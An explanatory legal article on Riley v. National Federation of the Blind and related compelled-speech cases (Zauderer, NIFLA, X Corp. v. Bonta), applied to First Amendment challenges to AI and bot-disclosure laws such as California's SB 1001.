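# Riley v. National Federation of the Blind and First Amendment limits on AI disclosure mandates

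## What did the Supreme Court decide in Riley, and why?

In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina* (1988), seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that North Carolina could not make paid fundraisers tell donors, before asking for money, what share of past donations had reached charities. Because the state wanted donors to hear an accurate number rather than an opinion, *Riley* has become a main authority for the view that the government needs a strong justification to make anyone state even a fact. Opponents now cite it against laws that would require bots to identify themselves, AI-made content to carry labels, or AI developers to publish facts about their systems.

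The First Amendment protects "the freedom of speech", and courts apply it to laws that make people speak as well as to laws that silence them. Compelled speech is a statement that the law requires a person or company to make. *First Amendment Limitations on Disclosure Requirements* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) gives the example of a public school that forces a student to recite the Pledge of Allegiance. A content-based regulation is a law that applies to speech because of what it says, or that dictates what a speaker must say.

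Content-based laws usually face strict scrutiny, the courts' most demanding test. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, meaning it burdens no more speech than its purpose requires. If a less restrictive alternative would serve that purpose, the legislature must use it, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Freedom of Speech* (2024). Few laws pass this test. Justice Neil Gorsuch restated the rule for the Court in March 2026 in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a case about talk therapy (reprinted in Barnett and Blackman, 2026). He called content-based laws "presumptively unconstitutional" and quoted *Riley* for each person's right to decide "how best to speak". He also listed the old exceptions, such as fraud, where the government can punish speech for its content without automatically facing strict scrutiny.

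Commercial speech, such as advertising, proposes a commercial transaction or is closely tied to one, and it gets less protection. A law restricting it generally has to advance a substantial interest directly and go no further than necessary. Some required factual statements in advertising face an even more lenient test, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*. Much of the argument in *Riley* was about whether a paid fundraiser's appeal counts as commercial speech.

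### The North Carolina Act

Charities often hire companies to raise money, and the companies keep part of what donors give. A study in North Carolina found that over five years the state's largest professional fundraisers had kept well over 50% of gross receipts as fees and costs. The legislature responded in 1985 by amending the state's Charitable Solicitations Act. Three parts of the amended Act reached the Supreme Court.

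One part of the law limited fundraisers' fees, which included the costs of the campaign. A fee of up to 20% of gross receipts counted as reasonable. A fee between 20% and 35% was unreasonable if the challenger showed that the appeal had not involved information or advocacy on public issues at the charity's direction. The law presumed a fee above 35% unreasonable, but the fundraiser could rebut this by showing that the campaign had involved such information or advocacy, or that the charity's ability to raise money or communicate would have suffered significantly without the fee. Even then, the fundraiser could lose, because a judge or jury decided case by case whether the fee was reasonable.

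Another part of the law required fundraisers to get a license. Volunteers could start asking for money as soon as they applied, while professionals had to wait for approval.

The remaining part of the law, which matters most here, required professional fundraisers to tell donors three things before any appeal for funds: the fundraiser's name, the employer's name and address, and the average percentage of gross receipts the fundraiser had turned over to charities in all its North Carolina campaigns during the previous 12 months. Of these disclosures, the plaintiffs challenged only the percentage.

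A coalition of fundraisers, charities and potential donors sued and won in two lower courts. The Supreme Court affirmed on June 29, 1988, striking down all three provisions in an opinion by Justice William Brennan. The vote was seven to two on the fees and the disclosure duty, and six to three on the license because Justice John Paul Stevens thought the licensing rule did not significantly burden charities' speech.

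The Court rejected the fee limits largely because of two earlier decisions. In *Schaumburg* (1980) it had struck down a village ordinance requiring charities to spend at least 75% of their receipts on charitable purposes, and in *Munson* (1984) a Maryland law that generally capped fundraising expenses at 25%. Those cases established that asking for charitable donations is fully protected speech, because the request normally comes with information and advocacy about a cause. They also established that a high fundraising percentage is poor evidence of fraud. A charity may spend heavily because it educates people while it asks, or because its cause is unpopular and donors are hard to find. In Brennan's view, North Carolina's rebuttable presumptions did not solve the problem, because a loose inference of fraud was still enough to make speakers prove their innocence in court. The state said it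 was protecting charities from bad bargains, but almost 60 charities besides the plaintiffs took a position before the Court, and all opposed the law.

The license failed on a narrower ground. The Act set no deadline for a decision, so an official could keep a fundraiser silent indefinitely.

### Why the disclosure duty fell

Brennan began by reasoning that a law forcing people to add something they would have left out "necessarily alters the content of the speech", a line later litigants have often quoted. A fundraiser who planned to open with the needs of blind people in North Carolina, for example, now had to open with a percentage. He therefore treated the disclosure duty as a content-based regulation. This step in the reasoning applies whether or not the added words are hostile, embarrassing or false.

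North Carolina answered that the percentage concerned only the fundraiser's profit, so the duty regulated commercial speech and should face a less demanding test. Brennan doubted that a professional's speech becomes commercial whenever it relates to the professional's pay. Without deciding that question, he assumed that the required statement might be commercial on its own, but held that it lost that character once it was "inextricably intertwined" with fully protected speech. Courts must consider "the nature of the speech taken as a whole" and the required statement's effect on it. He wrote that applying one test to the sentence about money and another to the sentence about the cause would be "both artificial and impractical".

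If the justices had treated the fundraiser's pitch as ordinary commercial speech, the state would have faced a much easier test. They did not treat the percentage disclosure as commercial speech because it was intertwined with fully protected speech. The opinion offers little guidance on how closely the commercial and protected parts of a message must be joined before the whole message gets full protection.

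The state next argued that making people speak is less serious than making them keep quiet. Brennan acknowledged "some difference" but gave it no constitutional weight where the speech is fully protected, because freedom of speech includes choosing what not to say. He relied on cases in which the Court had barred Florida from forcing newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticized, and New Hampshire from making a driver display the motto "Live Free or Die".

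Those cases involved opinions and slogans, while North Carolina required only a fact. Brennan replied that "either form of compulsion burdens protected speech", and he gave two hypothetical laws as examples. One would require anyone speaking in favor of a government project to begin every address with the average cost overrun on similar projects. The other would require anyone speaking for an incumbent candidate to state, during every solicitation, the candidate's recent travel budget. Both figures would be true, and listeners might want them, but the government would be choosing which true fact an audience hears first, and choosing one that helps the other side. The examples are persuasive, but both come from politics, where speech has its strongest protection. They apply to fundraising only because the Court had already put charitable appeals in the same class.

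So the state had to satisfy what Brennan called "exacting" scrutiny, which required "compelling necessity" and precise tailoring. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented, described this test as strict scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts now use "exacting scrutiny" for a somewhat milder test in areas such as campaign finance.

North Carolina said donors thought more of their money reached the charity than really did, and it wanted to correct that misperception. Brennan found this interest weaker than the state claimed. A charity can benefit from money it never receives, because an appeal that spreads its message is part of its work. Donors also know that raising money costs money. They could ask what share would go to the charity and refuse to give if they got no answer. Another state law, which nobody challenged, required the fundraiser to answer.

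Brennan weighed that modest benefit against a heavy burden. Small and unpopular charities usually depend on professional fundraisers, so they would have to disclose unfavorable percentages, while a charity running an equally expensive campaign with its own employees would disclose nothing. A spoken appeal also leaves little room for explanation. Brennan predicted that the percentage would be "the last words spoken" before the donor hung up or shut the door.

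The number itself could also mislead, as Brennan noted in footnote 12. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a fundraiser spent the past year running dinner dances that grossed $1,000,000. After the costs and the fee, the charities received $300,000, or 30%. The same fundraiser now goes door to door for a different charity, in a cheaper campaign that will pass on 70%. A woman who is thinking of giving $50 must first hear "30%", which is accurate for the past year. She will probably conclude that $15 of her gift will reach the charity, when the true amount is $35. If the two campaigns later count equally in the fundraiser's average, the next donor will hear 50%, which is wrong for both. The average can also make a campaign look better than it is. A fundraiser that ran only cheap campaigns in the past year could announce 70% while selling tickets to a dinner that will pass on 30%.

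Brennan also objected that the figure included expenses such as printing, which charities running their own campaigns paid too but never had to disclose. A more relevant number was readily available, since most fundraising contracts set the fee as a share of net receipts.

Finally, the Court named two alternatives to compelled disclosure. The state could itself publish the detailed financial forms that fundraisers already had to file, which would inform the public without dictating what fundraisers said in their appeals. It could also enforce its laws against fraud. The statute failed even if these methods were less efficient, since Brennan had written earlier in the opinion that the First Amendment "does not permit the State to sacrifice speech for efficiency". This is probably the weakest part of the reasoning. Published forms inform only the people who look them up, and in 1988 a person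 standing at the front door had no practical way to consult a form in a state office. The Court also cited no evidence that donors would look.

### Footnote 11 and the fundraiser's status

In footnote 11, Brennan wrote that a state may require a fundraiser "to disclose unambiguously his or her professional status", and that such a narrowly tailored rule would survive First Amendment scrutiny. The Act's unchallenged provisions already required fundraisers to name their employer, which Brennan treated as notice to donors that a professional would keep some of the money. But he conceded in the footnote that a name might not make this clear, because an employer called "Charitable Fundraisers of America" sounds like a charity.

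Requiring fundraisers to say that they are paid is a status disclosure, a required statement of what the speaker is, and it is the part of *Riley* closest to a law that requires a bot to identify itself. Brennan did not explain at length why it passes when the percentage disclosure fails, but "I am a paid fundraiser" is short, is true of the current conversation, leaves out the results of unrelated campaigns, and lets the donor ask for more. The main argument also relied partly on this disclosure, because donors who know they are talking to a professional have less need of a percentage.

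Justice Antonin Scalia joined everything in the opinion except this footnote. He pointed out that no one had asked the Court about such a rule, so the remark was dictum, meaning that it was unnecessary to the decision and did not bind later courts. He also thought it was wrong, because where speech has full protection, a state may punish particular acts of deliberate deception but may not impose a blanket disclosure rule on people who have misled nobody. He reasoned that most people assume workers get paid, and he expected volunteers to announce their status as a selling point. He preferred to assume that "the people are smart enough to get the information they need".

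Scalia's objection has logic behind it. If donors already know that solicitation costs money, as Brennan said when he rejected the percentage rule, it is not obvious why they need a warning that the solicitor is a professional. But Scalia was alone, since six justices joined the footnote and the two dissenters would have upheld the far more intrusive percentage rule.

### Rehnquist's dissent

Rehnquist, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, thought the majority had overlooked who was speaking. The older cases protecting solicitation had involved people such as Jehovah's Witnesses, who went door to door with religious literature and asked for contributions to cover the printing, whereas professional fundraisers were running a business. He observed that newspapers have to obey labor and antitrust law in their commercial operations, and he saw no reason to treat fundraising companies better.

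He compared the disclosure duty mainly to securities sales, where sellers must routinely give investors facts about what they are buying. North Carolina required only "relevant and verifiable facts" in a transaction that was at least partly commercial. Disclosing the percentage might make a donor less willing to give, but he thought it would have little if any effect on the charity's message.

In a brief reply in footnote 9, Brennan wrote that the securities comparison "entirely misses the point" because purely commercial speech is more open to compelled disclosure, and he cited *Zauderer*. That answer is sound only if one already accepts that a fundraising pitch is not purely commercial. The two men agreed that the state may require sellers to disclose facts, but disagreed about whether a professional fundraiser is a seller.

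Rehnquist's argument about the evidence was stronger. Neither side had shown how the disclosure rule would operate in practice. The majority predicted that it would "almost certainly hamper" fundraising and encourage professionals to leave the state, but Rehnquist wanted proof that the rule would dramatically reduce donations or impede a charity's message before he would strike it down. He also acknowledged that a fundraiser's past average was "only a very rough surrogate" for the share of donations the current campaign would pass on to the charity, and that the state had offered nothing to show that this share stays stable from one drive to the next.

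The record contained little evidence, so the outcome depended on which side had the burden of proof. The majority applied strict scrutiny, which puts that burden on the government, so the lack of evidence counted against North Carolina. Rehnquist, in dissent, presumed the statute valid and would have required the fundraisers to show otherwise.

### What remained of fraud law

Brennan had told the states to rely on their fraud laws. Fifteen years later, fundraisers in Illinois argued that *Riley* prevented states from using even those. The Supreme Court considered that argument in *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates, Inc.* (2003).

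VietNow, a charity for Vietnam veterans, hired telemarketing companies under contracts that let them keep 85% of what Illinois donors gave. Between July 1987 and the end of 1995, the companies collected about $7.1 million, of which roughly $1.1 million went to VietNow. The state attorney general sued for fraud and attached affidavits from 44 donors. One had asked how much of her contribution would go to fundraising expenses, and the caller told her 90% or more went to the veterans. Another was told there would be no labor expenses because all the members were volunteers.

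The Illinois courts dismissed the fraud claims. The state's highest court reasoned that the callers' statements were false only because the companies kept 85% of the donations without telling donors, and that the suit was therefore in effect a percentage limit on fundraising fees.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed that a complaint based solely on the 85% fee, or on the callers' failure to mention it at the start of each call, would deserve "swift dismissal" under *Riley*. She acknowledged that parts of the Illinois complaint fit that description, but the rest alleged lies. A state may sue a fundraiser who deliberately misleads donors about where their money will go, and it may use the fee arrangement as evidence that the statements were false.

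Such a suit threatens honest speakers less than a blanket rule does, because of what the state has to prove. In Illinois it had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the fundraiser knowingly made a false statement about something material, meant to mislead the listener, and succeeded. North Carolina's fee law had put the burden on the fundraiser. (The Illinois companies had not yet lost on the facts: the case came up on a motion to dismiss, so the justices took the donors' accounts as true.)

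Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, wrote separately that he would have found no fraud if the callers had promised only that donations would serve charitable purposes and the state's only evidence had been the 85% fee. He reasoned that donors can have no reasonable expectation about what fraction of their money goes to expenses.

Ginsburg also reviewed the disclosure rules that the Court had approved. She included a requirement to disclose a fundraiser's professional status, citing footnote 11. Scalia joined her opinion and did not renew his objection. Almost all states required charities and fundraisers to file reports on their costs, and by 2003 many states had put the reports on the internet, which made Brennan's preferred alternative much more useful than in 1988.

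## Which required statements get a more lenient test, and how did NIFLA change that?

A cereal maker must print nutrition facts on the box, and *Riley* does not undermine that rule. The box exists to sell cereal, so the required facts are commercial speech, and they are not intertwined with a charitable appeal. Courts review most required statements of this kind under a lenient test that comes from a case about a lawyer's newspaper advertisement.

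### The lawyer's advertisement

In the spring of 1982 an Ohio lawyer named Zauderer advertised in 36 newspapers for clients who had suffered injuries from the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive. He promised that clients who recovered no money would owe no legal fees. The advertisement drew well over 200 inquiries, and he filed suits for 106 women. Ohio's disciplinary office filed a complaint against him because the advertisement did not say that clients who lost might still owe the costs of the lawsuit. Most newspaper readers do not know that lawyers distinguish these costs from fees. Ohio's highest court reprimanded him.

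In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not punish a lawyer for the legal advice or the accurate drawing of a contraceptive device in his advertisements, but could punish him for leaving out the costs clients might owe. Justice Byron White reasoned that the First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly because the information is valuable to consumers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding a fact about his own services. Six justices took this view, including Rehnquist and O'Connor, who dissented in *Riley* three years later. Brennan, who wrote *Riley*, did not join this part of White's opinion.

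The rule White upheld applied to commercial advertising and required "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms on which the lawyer offered his services. Such a requirement is valid if it is reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing consumer deception and is neither unjustified nor so burdensome that it discourages advertising. Ohio did not need a survey to prove that the advertisement would mislead readers, because White thought the danger was self-evident.

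White also refused to strike down a disclosure rule merely because one could imagine another way to achieve its purpose, or because it addressed only part of a problem. In *Riley*, by contrast, the state's ability to publish the fundraisers' forms itself counted heavily against the disclosure duty.

### The stricter test for commercial speech

The other main test comes from the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980). The Court struck down a December 1973 order by New York's utility regulator that barred electric companies from all advertising that promoted the use of electricity. *Court Establishes Commercial Speech Test*, from the civics education site Annenberg Classroom, lists the test's four parts. If the speech is not misleading and does not involve illegal activity, the government needs a substantial interest to restrict it, and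 the rule must directly advance that interest and go no further than necessary.

White considered it important that *Central Hudson* involved a ban on advertising, while *Zauderer* involved a duty to add a sentence. Suppose a state worries that buyers underestimate what an electric heater costs to run. It could forbid heater advertisements or require each one to state the yearly running cost. The required sentence gives buyers more information and still lets the seller make a pitch. White noted that the Court had recommended disclosure in earlier cases as a milder alternative to suppression.

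*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that courts differ on how the *Central Hudson* and *Zauderer* tests fit together. Some apply *Central Hudson* to restrictions and *Zauderer* to required disclosures. Others treat *Zauderer* as an exception, so a disclosure that does not qualify for it can still survive under *Central Hudson*. A court can also avoid the choice by finding that a law passes *Central Hudson*, the stricter test, because the law would then pass *Zauderer* too.

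### Does the lenient test cover only misleading advertising?

White wrote about deception because that was Ohio's reason for the rule. Judges disagree about whether he was also setting a limit.

On the narrow reading, a state can use *Zauderer* only to correct advertising that would otherwise mislead people. White tied his holding to "preventing deception of consumers", and the Supreme Court has not upheld a disclosure under the test in any other setting. The National Institute of Family and Life Advocates (NIFLA), which represents anti-abortion pregnancy centers, argued similarly in *Brief of Amicus Curiae National Institute of Family and Life Advocates* (2026) that the test covers only people who have chosen to advertise, and only facts about their own goods or services. NIFLA was supporting church preschools in California that objected to a required notice about each child's right to attend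 religious services of his or her choice. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had upheld that notice under *Zauderer*.

The broad reading relies on White's reasoning more than on the facts of the case. If advertisers have little interest in withholding facts that consumers value, their interest is just as small when they have misled no one. Shoppers can use a cereal's sugar content even if the box makes no health claims. Courts have applied the test to country-of-origin labels on meat and to warnings about cigarettes and sugar. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the anti-deception limit as a minority position.

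The broad reading better explains why the test is lenient, though the narrow one is closer to what the Supreme Court has decided. A nutrition label requirement would probably be upheld under either reading, but under *Central Hudson* the government would have to show that the label directly helps buyers and requires no more than necessary. The choice can matter more for newer laws. In March 2026, the judge hearing xAI's challenge to a California law on AI training data cited the Supreme Court's limited use of *Zauderer* and applied the stricter test.

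### The licensed notice in NIFLA

NIFLA had earlier brought its own case to the Supreme Court, over a 2015 California law on crisis pregnancy centers. These centers offer free services to pregnant women and try to dissuade them from having abortions. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a five-justice majority, which held that the centers were likely to win their challenge to both notices the law required.

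Clinics with a state license had to tell clients that California offered free or low-cost family planning, prenatal care and abortion to eligible women, and give them a phone number. Clinics that were trying to talk women out of abortions therefore had to tell them how to get one at public expense. Thomas quoted *Riley*'s point that compelling a particular message "alters the content" of speech, which made the notice a content-based regulation.

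*Zauderer*'s more lenient test did not apply to California's notice. The notice was about the state's services, not the clinic's own, and Thomas called abortion "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". He applied White's word "uncontroversial" to the subject of the notice, though it could be read to mean only that the required fact is not in dispute, and nobody disputed that the state programs existed. His reading gave later challengers an argument against required statements that are plainly true.

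The Ninth Circuit had upheld the notice under a lower standard for "professional speech", meaning what licensed professionals say to clients. Thomas wrote that the Supreme Court had never recognized such a category, and he noted that *Riley* applied strict scrutiny to the speech of professional fundraisers. If a license were enough to reduce protection, a state could weaken any group's rights by licensing it, and one appeals court had applied the doctrine to fortune tellers.

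Thomas accepted lenient review for *Zauderer* disclosures and for rules on professional conduct that affect speech only incidentally, such as a doctor's duty to obtain informed consent before an operation. He also left open whether there might be a good reason to treat professional speech as a separate category.

Thomas found that the licensed notice failed even intermediate scrutiny. California said it wanted to inform low-income women about its programs, yet the requirement did not cover most of its nearly 1,000 community clinics. The state could also run its own information campaign. Thomas based this second point on Brennan's suggestion in Riley that North Carolina publish the fundraisers' forms, and on his statement that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. Brennan had made those arguments under strict scrutiny, so Thomas made them available against more laws by using them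 under a milder test.

### The unlicensed notice

Centers without a license had to say that the state had not licensed them as medical facilities and that no licensed medical professional provided or supervised their services. This was a status disclosure, much like the one Brennan had approved in *Riley*'s footnote 11. The Justice Department (2018) had argued that the notice required of licensed centers was invalid but that this one was constitutional. Thomas did not mention footnote 11. He left open whether *Zauderer* applied and held that the notice would fail even that test.

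His first reason was that California had not proved a harm that was more than "purely hypothetical". The state denied at oral argument that it had passed the law because women entered the centers without realizing what they were. It also pointed to nothing suggesting that women mistook the staff for licensed professionals. The services that triggered the notice, such as over-the-counter pregnancy tests, did not require a medical license.

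Thomas also thought the burden was too heavy. California dictated the exact words, no matter what a center said about itself, and required them in every advertisement. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to include a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages. A facility that offered only nonprescription contraceptives did not have to give the notice, although people were just as likely to think it was licensed.

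The Supreme Court did not decide whether a similar notice would be valid if the state had better evidence for it or made it less burdensome, and it left open the possibility that California would gather that evidence later in the case. States can therefore still require status disclosures after *NIFLA*. But a legislature would be wise to keep the required statement short and to collect evidence that people are mistaken about whom they are dealing with, which is much more than Justice White's opinion in *Zauderer* required of Ohio.

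### An assurance and a dissent

Thomas wrote that the Court was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products". Nutrition labels fit that description well. But he did not explain why those disclosures are constitutional or how courts should recognize new ones.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with three colleagues, predicted that the assurance would invite litigation, because virtually every disclosure law makes someone state a particular message. He cited laws that require signs by elevators showing where the stairs are and laws that require hospitals to tell parents about child car seats. He also thought the majority was treating the two sides of the abortion debate unequally. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Court had let Pennsylvania require doctors to tell women seeking abortions about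 materials on adoption, so he thought California should be able to require clinics to mention abortion.

Breyer cited footnote 11 and called the disclosure it approved "nearly identical" to the unlicensed notice. He considered it self-evident that patients might expect qualified medical care from a place that performs ultrasounds. He read the law as requiring 13 languages only in Los Angeles County and no more than two in most counties. He would have let centers challenge particular applications of the law that went too far. His reading of *Zauderer* seems more natural, but the majority required more proof.

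Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by three others in the majority, wrote in a concurrence that there was a real possibility California had targeted the centers for their beliefs. A later court could therefore treat *NIFLA* as a case about abortion and suspected bias. But Thomas did not base his opinion on that suspicion, and companies with no connection to abortion now rely on his opinion.

### What counts as controversial, and as commercial

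In *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit had to decide whether a warning about a disputed health risk could be "uncontroversial". It upheld an ordinance that made phone retailers warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal guidelines for radio-frequency exposure. The court acknowledged disagreement about the danger but reasoned that the ordinance did not make retailers "take sides in a heated political controversy" (quoted in Sokhansanj and Arnold).

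The same court rejected California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). Scientific debate over whether glyphosate causes cancer was enough to make the warning controversial, so it did not qualify for *Zauderer*.

The two rulings are easier to reconcile if a disclosure counts as controversial only when the required sentence itself is disputed, not whenever any scientific disagreement exists. Berkeley's phone notice described federal guidelines, so anyone could check its accuracy, whereas California's warning stated a conclusion about the evidence. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be distinguishing, without saying so, between disclosures about how a product works and those that imply it is harmful. The phone notice doesn't fit that distinction well, because it was a warning and still survived the challenge.

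Other cases have depended on whether the required speech is commercial. A California law made large social media companies report to the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that these reports were not commercial speech, because a company that described its practices in the state's categories was implicitly giving an opinion on how to moderate controversial content. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reports, although it suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies.

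Drug makers relied on *X Corp.* when they challenged an Oregon law on drug price increases. The law covers medicines that cost at least $100 a month and whose price rose by 10% or more in a year. It requires manufacturers to report the factors behind the increase, along with their costs, revenue and profits, to a state agency. The agency posts the reports online but generally withholds trade secrets.

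The drug makers lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Judge Lucy Koh, writing for two of the three judges, held that the reports were commercial speech because they gave buyers economic information about particular products. She reasoned that a drug's distribution costs mean little apart from its sale, whereas people argue about what counts as hate speech outside any sale. She found that the law passed *Central Hudson* and so did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

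Judge Carlos Bea, dissenting in part, thought that making companies explain their pricing strategy went beyond the terms of a sale and could not survive strict scrutiny. He also objected that Oregon's categories implied that only higher costs could justify a higher price. Koh answered that the government also chooses the categories on nutrition labels, and that shoppers know this.

Koh found further support in *Riley*. Brennan had recommended publishing the fundraisers' forms, so she doubted that he expected such reports to face strict scrutiny. She would have applied a more lenient test to reports to a government agency than to statements a company must make directly to the public, unless the reports had to include a political or ideological opinion. *X Corp.* might have barred that approach, but she did not have to decide whether it did because Oregon won either way.

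The drug makers asked the Supreme Court to review the decision in February 2026, in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026). On June 22 the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). A ruling could clarify how far commercial speech extends beyond advertising.

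### The order of the questions

When a law makes a company say something directly to the public, a court usually asks these questions in order:

1. Is the required statement commercial speech? Information about a product or a sale usually is. If the statement is an opinion on a political issue, or is inextricably intertwined with fully protected speech, the court applies strict scrutiny and the law will probably fail.
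2. If it is commercial, is it purely factual, uncontroversial and about the company's own product or service? Some judges also ask whether it prevents deception. If the answer is no, the court turns to *Central Hudson*.
3. If the statement qualifies for *Zauderer*, has the government shown a real problem that the statement would reasonably help to solve, without an undue burden?

A city might require gyms to state their cancellation fee in every advertisement. The fee is a fact about a sale, and a customer who does not know about it can lose money. If the city can point to complaints and the required sentence is short, the rule should survive under *Zauderer*. If the city also made gyms say that long contracts exploit their customers, that statement would be an opinion, so it would not qualify for *Zauderer*. A court might well hold that it was not commercial speech either.

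## Can a state require a bot to say that it is a bot?

California enacted the country's first bot-disclosure law in September 2018, three months after *NIFLA*. Such laws require whoever runs an automated system to tell people that they are dealing with one. The required statement is short, but a court can't always treat it as a fact about a sale, because people also use bots to campaign and write poetry.

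California's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), usually called SB 1001, prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent "to mislead the other person about its artificial identity" in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. The deception must also aim to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. An operator who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable. Under the law, an online account counts as a bot if it is automated and a person is behind none, or almost none, of what it does or posts. That excludes the account of someone who merely schedules posts or sets a vacation reply.

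### From misleading bots to sales and votes

Senator Robert Hertzberg's bill was much broader in March 2018. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018), that version covered any bot used with intent to mislead people, whatever the subject. Platforms with at least 50 million monthly U.S. visitors would have had 72 hours after a user's report to decide whether to label or remove a suspected bot. Hertzberg then agreed to amend the bill to presume an intent to mislead unless the operator disclosed the bot, which brought it close to a general duty to disclose.

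In April, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2018), a digital civil liberties group, opposed the bill, arguing that much of what bots post is people's own speech run through a program, and that a label that encourages readers to discount a speaker can do as much harm as silencing him. It also expected trolls to report real people as bots. In a second EFF letter in May, the attorney Jamie Williams quoted *Riley*'s line that compelled speech "necessarily alters the content of the speech". She added that the bill would spoil art that depends on hiding whether its author is a bot, and that enforcement could expose anonymous speakers.

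Later amendments limited the bill to sales and votes and removed the platforms' 72-hour duty. EFF called the result "a crucial victory". The final statute defines "online platform" as one with 10 million or more monthly visitors but doesn't use the term in the prohibition, so a bot on a small website is covered too. EFF misread the law when it praised it for targeting only platforms of that size.

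California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* still has its 2018 wording. Private citizens cannot sue under it directly, although Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* suggested that regulators and plaintiffs might use California's unfair competition law. There appears to be no reported enforcement action or First Amendment challenge, so the constitutional argument has to rely on cases about other speakers.

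A challenger relying on *Riley* would argue that a bot's output is the protected speech of the people behind it, and that "I am a bot" is a statement they would not otherwise make. The challenger would also argue that this statement is inextricably intertwined with the rest of what the bot says, so strict scrutiny applies to the whole, and that the law fails strict scrutiny because the state could prosecute fraud instead.

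### Whose speech a bot produces

It is easier to accept that a bot's output is human speech when the bot posts lines its author wrote than when it is a chatbot built on a language model, whose operator may not know what it will output next. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), an analysis of a later bot bill, relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which suggested that technology may weaken the link between what an AI system does and any person's right to speak. But the committee conceded that a person who carefully shapes a model's output to express his own views may have such a right.

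Barrett wrote only for herself, and her point would not defeat a challenge. The duty to disclose falls on the person or company using the bot, so someone with free speech rights still has to make a statement. But the state's position is stronger if the bot's other words are no one's protected speech, because the notice is then not intertwined with protected speech and looks much more like a product label.

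SB 1001's intent requirement complicates this for both sides. A state that proves an operator meant to deceive voters through a bot has also produced strong evidence that the bot's words were the operator's. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the *Houston Law Review*, points out that an operator who claims control over the bot to assert free speech rights may help prove the unlawful intent.

### Whether the law compels a statement

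In *Riley*, Brennan treated the percentage disclosure as content-based because it added words to the appeal, and Thomas reasoned the same way in *NIFLA*. Neither opinion required a showing that the state favored a viewpoint. This counts against one possible defense of California's SB 1001, which is that the notice merely identifies the speaker. *I Smell a Bot* takes this view, arguing that the law regulates how people communicate and leaves them free to express any opinion.

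Lamo and Calo (2019) argue in *Regulating Bot Speech* that a legislature that regulates every bot will probably cover speech that does no harm. If it regulates only bots involved in sales or elections, it has singled out subjects and can no longer claim that the law is content-neutral. They still recommend the narrower approach, and they would analyze a law like California's as compelled speech. In their section on that doctrine, they rely on *NIFLA* and *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1986) rather than *Riley*. In *Pacific Gas & Electric*, the Supreme Court would not let California make a utility carry other groups' messages in its billing newsletter.

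A better answer for California is that SB 1001 forbids a kind of deception and makes disclosure a complete defense, but doesn't require anyone to speak. An operator who doesn't intend to deceive anyone can leave the bot unlabeled, whereas North Carolina required every professional fundraiser, including honest ones, to announce a percentage. California could not have made this argument if the legislature had kept the presumption that silence shows an intent to mislead.

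*I Smell a Bot* applies *Riley* directly but misstates the disclosure required in that case as the names of potential donors, when it was a percentage of past donations. The comment concludes that a bot notice is less onerous and that SB 1001 would probably survive. Its comparison still works with the error corrected, because "I am a bot" cannot mislead a listener the way the percentage could.

### Footnote 11 and the charity callers

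If a court finds that SB 1001 compels speech, the state's most useful passage is footnote 11 of *Riley*, where Brennan approved a rule requiring fundraisers to disclose their professional status. Like "I am a paid fundraiser", "I am a bot" is brief and leaves the speaker free to say anything else.

The analogy is imperfect. Fundraisers who disclose their professional status warn donors that somebody will keep part of their money, while the word "bot" doesn't reveal who is paying or who profits. It instead corrects the mistaken belief that a person wrote the message. Without it, a shopper may think that a reviewer has worn the shoes, or a voter may think that a neighbor cared enough to write.

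Challengers will reply that footnote 11 is dictum, as Scalia objected at the time. They are right, but the Court cited the footnote again in *Telemarketing Associates* in 2003, in an opinion Scalia joined. Challengers can also cite the Fourth Circuit's 2005 decision in *National Federation of the Blind v. Federal Trade Commission*, though it helps the state more. In that case, the national organization whose North Carolina affiliate had won *Riley* joined another charity in challenging a federal telemarketing rule. The rule required paid callers to say promptly which charity they represented and that they were asking for a donation. Judge Wilkinson, writing for two of the three judges, upheld it.

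So an appeals court has let the government require identifying statements at the start of a fully protected charitable appeal, from the same kind of speaker as in *Riley*. The decision does not bind courts in California. The rule at issue also barred late-night calls, and a call to someone's home intrudes on privacy in a way that a chat window the customer opened does not.

*NIFLA* is the more serious obstacle because the Court rejected a status disclosure in that case. Justice Thomas objected to the lack of evidence and to the long script California required unlicensed pregnancy centers to use. SB 1001 prescribes no script, so its burden is far lighter.

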